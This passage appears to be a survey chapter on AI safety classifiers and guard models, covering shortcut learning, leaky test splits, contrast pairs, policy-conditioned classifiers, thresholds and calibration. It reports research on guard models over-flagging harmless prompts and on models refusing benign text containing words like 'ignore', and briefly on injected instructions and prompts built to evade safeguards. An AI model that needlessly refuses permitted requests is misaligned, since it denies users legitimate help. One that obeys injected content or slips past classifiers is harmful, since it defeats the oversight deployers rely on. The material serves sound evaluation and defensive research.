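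*DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, calls this *gradient starvation* and the tendency to learn simple features first *simplicity bias*. It offers both as an intuition for why its models learned formatting and sensitive keywords before harmful intent. The arithmetic above also applies to a classifier, but it does not show which features will be easy for a particular network to learn.

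Frequency matters too. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for likely shortcuts in guard models' training data with *local mutual information*, which scores how strongly a word $w$ goes with a label $y$:

$$\text{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The logarithm is large when the word makes the label much more likely, and the factor in front is large when the word and label often occur together. In the original collection of 2,000 messages, a drug name appears in every violation and scores $0.5 \ln 2 \approx 0.35$. A phrase such as "without her noticing" might appear in 40 violations and no allowed messages. When it appears, it predicts the label as well as the drug name does, and it has much more to do with the policy, but it scores only 0.014.

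Tasawong and colleagues applied the measure to WildGuard's training data. The five items most strongly tied to the "safe" label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". The language models that wrote much of this data tended to phrase safe prompts as questions and harmful ones as commands. A classifier can therefore lower its training loss by rating commands as more likely to be harmful, even though no policy prohibits them.

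Developers often use synthetic examples because the cases they need are rare. *CG-Probes* (2026), a study of guardrails for patients' questions, drew on 10,128 real queries that a language model had graded. Of these, 28 received the top grade on one safety scale and two received it on another. The researchers kept all 30 for evaluation and had a model rewrite other patients' questions to supply the missing training examples.

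Borderline messages can be just as rare. If one message in 2,000 is a frank question about lethal doses, a random sample of 10,000 messages will contain about five of them. Those five contain most of the information about where the health service's policy sets the boundary, but getting all of them wrong lowers a model's accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

### Shortcuts that researchers have found

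The oldest well-known example involves identity terms. Words such as "gay" appeared disproportionately in abusive comments in the training data for early toxicity classifiers, so the classifiers learned to give high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that contained them. HateCheck, a test set from 2021, can reveal this kind of error because it includes sentences that differ only in the group they target. More recently, Gomez and colleagues found that their models' decisions changed with the random seed more often for texts about LGBTQ topics than for texts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist. This inconsistency does not establish that the models flagged LGBTQ texts too often.

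Guard models for chatbots have a similar problem with alarming vocabulary. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* lists harmless prompts that the model flagged because they used "charge", "punish" or "burn it down" figuratively, or merely mentioned a sensitive subject. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a request for synonyms of "happy" that the writer can "murder" in an essay. A monitor that reads one language model's internal activations flagged the request, and another model refused to answer it.

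*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured this on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks on language models. The false positive rate of Granite, IBM's guard model, rose from 1.77% on prompts with one such word to 10.62% on prompts with three. For Qwen3Guard it rose from 0% to 3.54%. The percentages imply 113 prompts in each group, so Granite's false positives rose from 2 to 12 and Qwen3Guard's from 0 to 4. The evidence for this pattern is suggestive for Granite and weak for Qwen3Guard.

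ShieldGemma flagged none of these prompts, but this may be weak evidence that it learned a good rule, since a classifier that flags little will produce few false flags whatever it has learned. In tests by Tasawong and colleagues, a ShieldGemma model found only 66% of harmful prompts on average across six benchmarks, the lowest recall of the six models they compared.

Tasawong and colleagues tested the influence of vocabulary more directly. They drew words at random from the 100 most strongly associated with the "harmful" label and strung them together into prompts that asked for nothing. WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard generally flagged more of these prompts as they got longer. Lengthening strings of random words did not have this effect.

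They then tried to remove the influence of keywords from WildGuard's verdicts. They shuffled the words of each prompt to destroy its meaning, ran the model on the result, and subtracted part of that score from the original one. At full strength, the correction for harm-related words raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%, so the keywords had been producing correct flags as well as false ones. Alarming words are more common in harmful prompts, and a classifier that ignores them will miss some of those prompts unless it has learned a better way to recognize harm.

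Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that four guard models also treated blunt, explicit wording as a sign of harm, and that training one of them on harmless but alarming prompts taught it a new shortcut based on phrasing.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports something similar for language models trained to resist malicious instructions. One model refused 70% to 71% of harmless texts that contained words such as "ignore" or "override", including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. Another model was trained partly on harmless security documents labelled as safe. It would help to "override timeout settings" but refused to explain how to bypass certificate checks in a development environment. It had learned to refuse requests that combined a trigger word with security terms, a narrower shortcut than refusing any request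 that contained the trigger word.

A classifier can also learn to depend on the format of its input. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) argue in *UNIGUARD* that a guard model trained on single prompts and responses often fails when the same harm appears in a long conversation or a log of an AI agent's actions. They converted 1,000 public safety cases into several formats each and fine-tuned a small Qwen3Guard model on the results. Its F1 rose by 57 points on a benchmark of agent logs and by 45 points on average across that benchmark and two others, but barely changed on ordinary prompts and responses. Format probably explains only part of the gain, because the other two benchmarks also supply policies that the model had not seen, and the new training data included kinds of failure specific to agents.

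Length can work in the same way. If most of the long messages in a training set are violations, a classifier can learn to treat length as evidence of harm. The health service would then see more false flags when patients began pasting in hospital discharge letters, even if the classifier handled the drug names in them correctly.

### Test sets that share their sources with the training data

A held-out test reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on some of the test items. Developers usually combine public datasets for training and set aside a random part of the mixture for testing. Each dataset has its own patterns of wording, layout and topic, and these appear in both the training and test data.

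In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates test scores. He combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a Llama model. He scored them by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

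The AUC was 0.996 when Fomin mixed the datasets and split them at random. It fell to 0.912 when he held out one dataset at a time, training on the rest and testing on the one held out. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The drop also varied between datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by identifying the source dataset. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time.

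This is good evidence that a random split overstates performance, but weaker evidence that source-specific shortcuts are the reason. The dataset that fell to 69.1% was half malicious and half harmless, so recognising it would not have revealed the labels. When Fomin removed 14 features that looked like shortcuts, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, and he does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Some of the drop may come from kinds of attack that appear in only one dataset. The cause makes little difference to the warning for deployers, since live traffic is also a source the classifier has never seen, but it does affect the repair. New kinds of attack call for more varied examples, and removing shortcuts would not help with them.

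A test set needs new sources for its harmless prompts as well as its harmful ones. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) trains a classifier on 13,000 harmful prompts from one collection and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a general set of requests to chatbots. Its test set takes harmful prompts from three other collections, but all 2,000 harmless ones come from AlpacaEval again. A classifier that had learned to pass anything resembling AlpacaEval would have a low false positive rate on this test, even if it flagged many harmless prompts from the health service's users.

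Prompts written specially for a test avoid the overlap but have their own problems. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. But the new sample is small, with a margin of error of about eight points either way, and the new prompts were of different kinds and may have been harder.

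A good score on unfamiliar data can also mislead. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that when many rules fit the training data, one of them may do well on a new dataset by accident. The drug-name rule, for example, would do well on any new dataset whose harmless messages happened not to mention drugs.

### Contrast pairs

A *contrast pair* is two nearly identical inputs with opposite correct labels. For the health service, one message might ask which painkillers are dangerous with alcohol "so I can keep them away from my husband", and the other "so I can slip them to my husband". Both could name the same drug, have the same length and use the same alarming words. A classifier that relies only on those features gives both the same answer, so it gets exactly one right.

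This is why the score should count pairs. On a set of such pairs, the drug-name rule is right on 50% of messages and 0% of pairs. In general, if a classifier is right on a share $a$ of the messages, and $a$ is at least one half, the share of pairs on which it is right both times satisfies

$$2a - 1 \;\le\; \text{pair accuracy} \;\le\; a$$

A classifier that is 80% accurate on single messages can get both messages right in anywhere from 60% to 80% of pairs. The figure is 60% if every mistake falls in a different pair, and 80% if the mistakes come two to a pair.

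*BoardSafety* (2026), a test of whether language models can judge the safety of operations on electronic circuit boards, shows that a single accuracy figure can hide large differences between types of cases. One model judged both items correctly in 11 of 16 pairs that differed in the board, but in only 4 of 15 pairs that differed in whether an operating value was just inside or just outside a limit. The second result is no better than chance, since guessing "safe" or "unsafe" would get both items right about a quarter of the time.

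*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) traces the method to work from 2020 that made small edits to existing test items to change their labels. HaloGuard's developers wrote pairs for every subcategory of harm in their policy, both to strengthen the classifier and to test it. They based the harmless requests on what a teacher, journalist, security worker or clinician might plausibly ask. This makes the pairs more like real traffic, but the harmless and harmful requests may then differ in more than intent. If the harmless ones usually mention a profession, the classifier can learn to treat any mention of a profession as evidence that a request is harmless.

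XSTest, a widely used benchmark, contains both harmful prompts and harmless ones with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Developers often take a good score as evidence that a classifier understands the prompts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.80% for its guard model and concludes that the model handles harmful words in safe contexts well. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about its own model.

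Tasawong and colleagues found that WildGuard's precision was 98.4% on XSTest but 39.9% on OR-Bench. Both benchmarks test for needless refusals, but they may contain different proportions of harmful prompts, which would also affect precision. The researchers attribute the high precision on XSTest to wording. On average, 29.4% of the words in XSTest's harmless prompts were associated with the "safe" label in WildGuard's training data, close to the 33.0% in that data. In OR-Bench the figure was 14.6%.

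But WildGuard must use more than keywords to separate the two groups, because XSTest's *harmful* prompts contain these "safe" words at an even higher rate, 36.2%, and it still caught 91.5% of those prompts. WildGuard has probably learned part of the intended distinction and relies on wording in cases that part doesn't cover.

A related test uses pairs that should get the same label. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models often changed their verdict on a text when it was paraphrased without changing its meaning, and that training them to give consistent scores across paraphrases reduced this without lowering benchmark accuracy. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) compared 341 sentences with versions in which a recently coined word replaced an older one. Six of 20 models changed their label on more than 10% of the pairs. OpenAI's moderation service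 never changed its label, but only because it gave every sentence the same one. Measuring stability is therefore useful only alongside a test on pairs that should get different labels.

A classifier can pass a set of contrast pairs without having learned the policy. The pairs rule out only the shortcuts that their writers thought to hold constant, and the edit that distinguishes the two prompts in a pair can introduce a new one. In the painkiller example, a classifier could pass by treating "keep away" as safe, then wrongly flag a worried relative who phrases the question differently. *The Illusion of Intent* gives a reason to check for such cues. In its tests, removing telltale words from prompts lowered the AUC of several classifiers built on models' activations from 1.0 to below 0.10. Chance is 0.5, so the remaining cues were misleading the classifiers into ranking most harmless prompts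 above harmful ones.

A deployer also can't use contrast pairs to estimate the error rate on live traffic, because their writers choose difficult cases and include equal numbers of violating and allowed messages. If the health service's classifier fails 40 pairs out of 100, the deployer knows that the disagreement region includes messages like the ones in those 40 pairs, but still has to find out how often users send them.

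## Classifiers that read the policy at run time

A *policy-conditioned classifier* receives the written policy as input each time it judges an item, so a deployer can change what the classifier enforces by editing the text. It therefore has to handle the same message under different policies, whereas a contrast pair varies the message under one policy. The deployer no longer needs its own training labels, but the classifier must base its verdicts on the policy text rather than on general ideas about harm.

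### What goes in and what comes out

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a policy-conditioned classifier that anyone can download in a 20-billion or 120-billion-parameter version. The deployer puts the policy in the system message, which holds the operator's instructions, and the content to be judged in the user's message. The model writes its reasoning on a separate channel, then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies. The output can be a single 0 or 1, or a short record with the verdict, the identifiers of the violated rules and a sentence or two of explanation.

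The health service might have rule M1 against using medicines to harm someone, rule M2 against obtaining them illegally, and an exception for frank questions about dangerous doses. If a user asks where to buy sedatives without a prescription, the classifier should return "violating" and "M2". A reviewer who handles a complaint can then compare the message with M2. The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of how it reached its verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that such reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy supplied.

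If a new law requires the service to prohibit questions about ordering from pharmacies abroad, its staff add a line to the policy, and the classifier applies it to the next message. They can also test the wording on stored messages before adding it. With a conventional classifier, they would have to relabel old examples and retrain.

Let $P$ be the policy text, $f_P$ the classifier's decisions when it receives that text, and $t_P$ the decisions a careful reader would reach from the text alone. The earlier upper limit on the error rate still holds, with $t_P$ in place of the training labels:

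$$Q(f_P \neq g) \;\le\; Q(t_P \neq g) + Q(f_P \neq t_P)$$

The term $Q(t_P \neq g)$ measures what the text fails to express, and better writing can reduce it. The term $Q(f_P \neq t_P)$ measures how often the model departs from the text, which depends mostly on how its developers trained it.

### Training on policies that contradict each other

If every training example comes with the same policy, the policy text doesn't help predict the label, and the model can learn to label posts without using it. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, dealt with this by giving the same posts opposite labels under different policies. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, and then four variants of each, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects they also made three to five smaller variants of every policy,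 for example by removing one group from the list of protected groups. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on the resulting combinations of policy, post and label to return a single token, 0 or 1.

If one policy protects a group and another leaves it out, a classifier that ignores the policy will give the same answer under both when a post insults that group. It will be right under only one of them, however much it has learned about hate speech in general. The smaller variants are probably the most valuable part of this training, because with only five levels of strictness, a model could learn to flag more or less depending on how strict a policy sounds, without applying any particular rule.

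The method needs policies with clear answers, because a model can do well under a vague policy by guessing what most people find offensive. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, and used a GPT-4-based tool to label the same posts under both wordings. They reviewed the posts whose labels differed, revised the policy, and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. A deployer could use the same procedure to find ambiguous wording in its own policy, but it would miss passages that the tool misinterprets in the same way under both wordings. Consistent labels from one tool also do not guarantee that people would agree.

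On the researchers' own hate speech test, CoPE scored an F1 of 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o and 74% for Llama Guard 3, which has fixed categories. The test used posts and policy variants that CoPE had not seen, but the variants came from the same original policies as the training data. On Ethos, a public hate speech dataset, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84% and Llama Guard 3 scored 83%. The gap may be smaller on Ethos because Llama Guard's own definition of hate speech happens to be close to the one behind the dataset.

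Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE only in English and deliberately left out rules that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. The health service's policy depends heavily on intentions, so CoPE's results are weak evidence that this training would work there.

DynaGuard, a guard model from 2025, also takes user-supplied rules in its prompt. Its developers fine-tuned it to judge conversations against such rules and built a companion benchmark, DynaBench. According to *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), DynaBench's rules often concern general conduct, such as "Never use emojis", so the task is closer to following instructions than to applying a safety policy.

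OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard by training its general-purpose gpt-oss reasoning models to reason from a supplied policy to a label. It avoided training the written reasoning directly, to keep it useful for understanding how the models reach their decisions.

### Several policies at once

OpenAI tested these models by giving them several policies together and asking for a verdict under each. It counted a model as correct on a text only if every verdict matched the reference labels.

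| Model | Texts judged correctly under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal version) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

A score of 46.3% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. If each text came with five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right about 86% of the time on each policy would get about 46% of texts entirely right. OpenAI does not give the number of policies or texts, so it is hard to tell whether the 3.1-point lead over gpt-5-thinking is noise. The 13.8-point gain over gpt-oss-120b is stronger evidence that the extra training helped. On ToxicChat, a public benchmark of chatbot queries, gpt-5-thinking was slightly ahead, with an F1 of 81.0% compared with 79.3%.

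OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be preferable for complex risks. The health service might therefore train a classifier for a rule that has stayed the same for years and has many reviewed examples. It would have no such examples for the new rule on foreign pharmacies.

### Deleting and reordering rules

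A policy-conditioned classifier can be accurate without using the policy much. Most policies prohibit similar things, so a model that applies ordinary ideas of harm will often be right. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested for this in *LPG*. They took cases that violated known rules, deleted only those rules from the policy so that the correct verdict became "safe", and ran the classifier again.

| Model | Verdicts that switched to "safe" |
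|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% |

When the researchers deleted the whole policy, all three models defaulted to "safe" and their F1 fell below 6%. DynaGuard's verdicts therefore depended on having a policy, but often not on the specific rule the content broke. Suppose the health service's classifier flags all 5,000 messages it receives each day about foreign pharmacies, and the service then lifts its ban on those questions. If only 36% of the verdicts switched, the service would still reject 3,200 of these messages a day under a rule it had repealed.

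The comparison between models is less certain than it appears in the table, because Li and colleagues do not make clear whether a case that a model had already judged safe counts as a switch. This matters most for Qwen3-4B, whose F1 of 26.9% with the full policy suggests that it missed most violations to begin with. Some of the remaining rules may also have covered the same content, in which case "unsafe" was still right. But that would affect all three models, so it can't easily explain the gap between 36% and 82%.

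The researchers also changed the order of the rules, which should make no difference unless a policy gives earlier rules priority. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%, and 86.7% of its verdicts stayed the same. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 72.8%, but with reasoning it stayed at about 77%. The accuracy of GuardReasoner-3B, another guard model, rose from 60.7% to 67.1%, although only 65.7% of its verdicts stayed the same.

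Li and colleagues treat the large standard deviations of these consistency figures, 31 to 47 points, as further evidence that verdicts change arbitrarily. But when each case is either consistent or not, the standard deviation follows from the average:

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)} = \sqrt{0.867 \times 0.133} \approx 0.34$$

This is the figure they report for DynaGuard, so the standard deviations add nothing to the averages.

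They ran these tests to motivate their own rival guard model, LPG. LPG has to name the rules that content violates, and they designed its training data so that no two examples share the same list of rules. Their interest in showing DynaGuard's weaknesses calls for some caution, but a deployer can easily repeat both tests with its own policy and any classifier it is considering.

### The same picture under different policies

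A photograph of a naked patient may be acceptable on a medical education site but not on a children's site. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from such cases, with 265 images and 2,000 image-policy combinations. It reports F1 and a *Policy Shift Score*, which uses pairs of cases with the same image but policies that require opposite answers. As with contrast pairs, a model gets credit only if both answers are correct. A classifier that ignores the policy scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

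| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner-VL, a guard model for images, usually gives an image the same verdict under both policies, so its Policy Shift Score is far below that of random guessing. Its F1 of 59.2% doesn't show that it follows policies. About half of the cases are violations, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of roughly 67% and a shift score of zero.

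PolicyShiftGuard is the researchers' own model. They trained it partly on pairs of prompts that share an image $x$ but have different policies, one that blocks the image and one that allows it. If $s(x, P)$ is the model's score for "unsafe", the training adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\; m - [\,s(x, P_{\text{block}}) - s(x, P_{\text{allow}})\,]\big)$$

The penalty disappears once the score under the blocking policy exceeds the score under the allowing policy by the margin $m$. A model that ignores the policy gives the same score under both, so it always receives the full penalty. Without the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 was 59.2% instead of 76.9%, even though it trained on the same additional examples.

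Song and colleagues designed both the model and the benchmark, and half of the test uses the same family of policies as the training. The model's F1 was 86.8% on that half but 67.0% on held-out policies, lower than Gemini's 74.2%. The model's Policy Shift Score fell much less, from 73.8% to 70.4%, and stayed higher than Gemini's. The model seems to have learned to respond to a change of policy, but not always to apply an unfamiliar policy correctly.

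*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* tests models on policies that conflict with common ideas of harm. Its benchmark, SafeEditBench, pairs about 60 harmful images with copies edited to remove the harmful part. Human annotators labelled every image under five policies. The strictest prohibits any image of a kiss, while the most permissive allows every image in the set, including depictions of self-harm. Under the permissive policy, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified only 47% of the images correctly.

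The paper attributes such errors to a mismatch between the models' prior notions of harm and the rules supplied. This probably explains much of the problem, but the permissive policy also mentions limits on incitement to violence and targeted harassment, so its text may have given a model some basis for flagging a few images. Scores were low even on one of the two policies, out of five, that the paper describes as close to mainstream norms, where no model's F1 exceeded 41%. F1 tends to be lower when a policy prohibits few of the images, however, so scores under different policies are hard to compare.

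In the same study, ordinary fine-tuning on the permissive policy alone produced a model that answered "safe" for every image under all five policies. A model can evidently lose its ability to use a policy if its training never requires it to do so.

### Policies with exceptions

Real policies contain exceptions and rules that apply only in certain circumstances. To test how well models handle these, Zhang and colleagues paired each of 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots with three policies of increasing difficulty. A model had to list every rule the conversation violated and no others. The last two columns show the share of conversations for which the list was exactly right.

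| Level | What the policy contains | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Rules that can each be judged alone | 16.1 | 54.0% | 38.6% |
| L1 | The L0 rules, plus exceptions and conditional rules | 28.7 | 35.3% | 2.0% |
| L2 | Rules of all these kinds, rewritten around invented concepts | 33.0 | 12.9% | 0.2% |

In one conversation about privacy, a chatbot explains how to use a named person's public posts without saying that this is not legal advice. This would normally violate an L0 rule, but an L1 exception waives the rule because the user faces an urgent deadline. The exception instead requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves. The chatbot does not do this, so it violates the exception's requirement. A model that judged each rule separately would wrongly report a violation of the L0 rule.

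This measure is much stricter than scoring a yes-or-no decision. If a conversation violates three rules and the model lists only two of them, the model scores nothing, even though it correctly found a violation. The missing rule would make no difference to a deployer that blocks every violation, but it would matter to one that tells users which rule they broke or imposes a different penalty for each.

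An exact match also becomes harder simply because there are more rules to judge. Zhang and colleagues report a *disagreement rate*, which is the number of rules wrongly included or left out, divided by the number that appear in either the model's list or the correct one. GPT-5.5's rate was 10.3% at L0, 15.3% at L1 and 30.8% at L2. Conversations violate an average of 5.5, 6.3 and 6.8 rules at these levels, so GPT-5.5 made roughly 0.6 errors per conversation at L0, one at L1 and two to three at L2. That is about 4% of all the rules in the policy at both L0 and L1, and 6% to 9% at L2. The longer list could explain much of the fall from 54.0% to 35.3%, but at L2 the model was also less accurate on individual rules.

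GPT-5.5 scored highest of ten general-purpose models on a measure that allows small errors, though Claude Opus 4.7 had slightly more exact matches at L0 and L2. Many errors at L0 resemble the shortcuts that conventional classifiers learn. Models matched a phrase in the conversation to a rule without accounting for who had said it or whether the speaker was rejecting it. At L1 they often applied an exception because one phrase seemed relevant, even though the rest of the conversation ruled the exception out.

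gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did so poorly at L1 mainly because it had trouble combining many rules, not because it misunderstood nearly every rule. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time, with the relevant context already organised, its exact matches rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. A deployer could avoid some of this difficulty by splitting the policy, but would then need about 29 requests per conversation instead of one. The researchers tested DynaGuard-8B only one rule at a time, and it had 6.5% exact matches at L0 and almost none at L1 or L2.

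Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and three models chose the labels by majority vote. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they reviewed, but even a few wrong labels can greatly lower an exact-match score. If 1% of the labels were wrong at random, about 28% of the L2 policies would contain at least one wrong label, so a perfect classifier could match only 72% of them. That error rate would not explain a score of 12.9%. The invented concepts make L2 unlike any real policy, but they test whether a model can apply definitions it could not have learned in training.

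### Unclear text, old assumptions and delay

A classifier that reads the deployer's policy directly no longer depends on a shortened guideline for annotators, a majority vote that hides their disagreements, or labels made before the policy was last revised. But the deployer still has to put its intentions in writing. If the health service's policy does not say why it allows questions about lethal doses, the model has as little guidance as an annotator would on how to treat the novelist who wants a believable poisoning.

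A policy that spells out every rule and exception may be too long for the classifier to apply well. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard gives reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but that early tests suggest 400 to 600 tokens works best. Meta's policy is far longer than 10,000 tokens. OpenAI suggests compressing long policies and notes that each additional policy in the prompt reduces accuracy slightly. A deployer that compresses its policy has to choose which exceptions to cut, as it would when writing a guideline for annotators. But Majumdar and colleagues found that detailed rules and exceptions reduced over-flagging. OpenAI's guide also recommends avoiding words such as "generally", stating which rule takes precedence in a conflict, and sending ambiguous cases to people.

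The model also retains notions of harm from its earlier training. These help when the policy doesn't cover a case and the deployer agrees with common opinion, but they do the most damage when a deployer permits something that most others prohibit. The health service does this whenever it answers a frank question about an overdose, so it should test those questions separately instead of relying on a model's average score.

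A model that follows written instructions may also follow instructions in the content it is supposed to judge. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its models say "access granted" when the system message prohibited it. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard passed 72.8% of the tests and the smaller version passed 51.2%. Both scored lower than the models they were built from. The tests used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so they show a risk for classification but don't measure it.

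Cost and delay depend mostly on whether the model reasons before it answers. In tests by Song and colleagues, the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-4B took 89 milliseconds per case without reasoning and 20 seconds with it. At those speeds, if each copy of the model handled one message at a time, the health service would need about one copy to check its million daily messages without reasoning and more than 230 with it.

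Reasoning takes extra time and does not always improve accuracy. It helped Qwen3-4B in the rule-deletion test, and Zhang and colleagues found that more reasoning helped GPT-5.5 on policies with exceptions or invented concepts but made little difference on simple rules. In contrast, Song and colleagues got an F1 of 64.6% when they trained their 7-billion-parameter model to reason first and 76.9% when they trained it to answer directly. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA that can answer with or without reasoning. Its average F1 on two tests of custom policies was 0.85 in both modes, and without reasoning it answered in about 33 milliseconds on text. Reasoning seems most worthwhile for a general-purpose model with a complicated policy, and less so for a small classifier trained to give a verdict directly.

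OpenAI limits computation by running a fast classifier first and sending only what it flags to a slower model that reads the policy. But the fast classifier learned its rule from labels. If the health service's fast classifier learned to pass questions about foreign pharmacies as harmless, the policy edit that prohibits them has no effect until the service also changes that classifier.

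## Thresholds, calibration and the share of harmful traffic

A fast classifier can flag many messages if its only job is to pick which ones a slower model checks. A deployer who used the same classifier to close accounts would want far fewer flags. One model can often do both jobs with a different threshold for each, but the usual default of 0.5 is rarely right for either.

### What a threshold of 0.5 assumes

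Suppose that a classifier's score $p$ is the true probability that a message violates the policy. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false flag and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the message costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ on average, because it is a mistake only if the message is allowed. Passing it costs $p\,c_{FN}$ on average. Flagging is at least as cheap when $(1-p)\,c_{FP} \le p\,c_{FN}$, which rearranges to

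$$p \;\ge\; \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false flag. The health service could estimate this ratio by asking how many permitted questions it would block to stop one violation. If the answer is four, a miss is four times as bad as a false flag and the threshold is 0.2. The answer depends on what the service does with a flagged message.

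| What happens to a flagged message | How the two errors compare | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A slower model checks it | A miss is 99 times as bad | 0.01 |
| The service blocks it | A miss is 4 times as bad | 0.20 |
| The service closes the user's account | A false flag is 4 times as bad | 0.80 |

A threshold of 0.5 is right only when the two errors are equally bad.

The same reasoning gives two thresholds when a deployer can also send messages to reviewers. Suppose the deployer assigns a loss of 1 to a false flag, 4 to a miss and 0.1 to a review, and reviewers are always right. Passing a message has the lowest expected loss if its score is below 0.025, and blocking it has the lowest if its score is above 0.9. Messages with scores in between should go to a reviewer.

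Some deployers start with a limit on false flags instead. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning's Razor* that practical systems often need a false positive rate below 1%. They fine-tuned a Llama model to reason before judging whether text was safe. At a threshold of 0.5, it averaged 76.9% recall and a 15.3% false positive rate across nine benchmarks. At those rates, the health service would catch 7,690 violations and wrongly flag about 151,000 messages a day, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct.

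### Calibration

The cost rule works only if the scores are probabilities. A classifier has good *calibration* if about 20% of the messages it scores near 0.2 violate the policy, and likewise for every other score. Some scores are not meant to be the probability that a message violates the policy. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) excludes commercial moderation services because their scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". *ProbGuard* (2026) trains a guard model to output the probability that the model it monitors will go on to write something unsafe.

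The usual measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It uses a model's *confidence*, the probability that the model gives to whichever answer it chose, so a score of 0.1 counts as "allowed" with a confidence of 0.9. Researchers sort $N$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\,\big|$$

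Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers have an average confidence of 0.95 and 84% are right, and the other 200 have an average confidence of 0.65 and 60% are right. The ECE is $0.8 \times 0.11 + 0.2 \times 0.05$, or 9.8%.

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on public datasets of prompts and responses. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge, which judges only responses). The highest averages were 28.5% for prompts and 28.0% for responses. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. Several models gave most of their answers a confidence above 90%, whether or not the answers were right.

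Classifiers can also be underconfident. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% on prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. That F1 means at most 13.4% of its answers were wrong. If both figures describe the same answers, overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE, so WildGuard must often have been right with low confidence.

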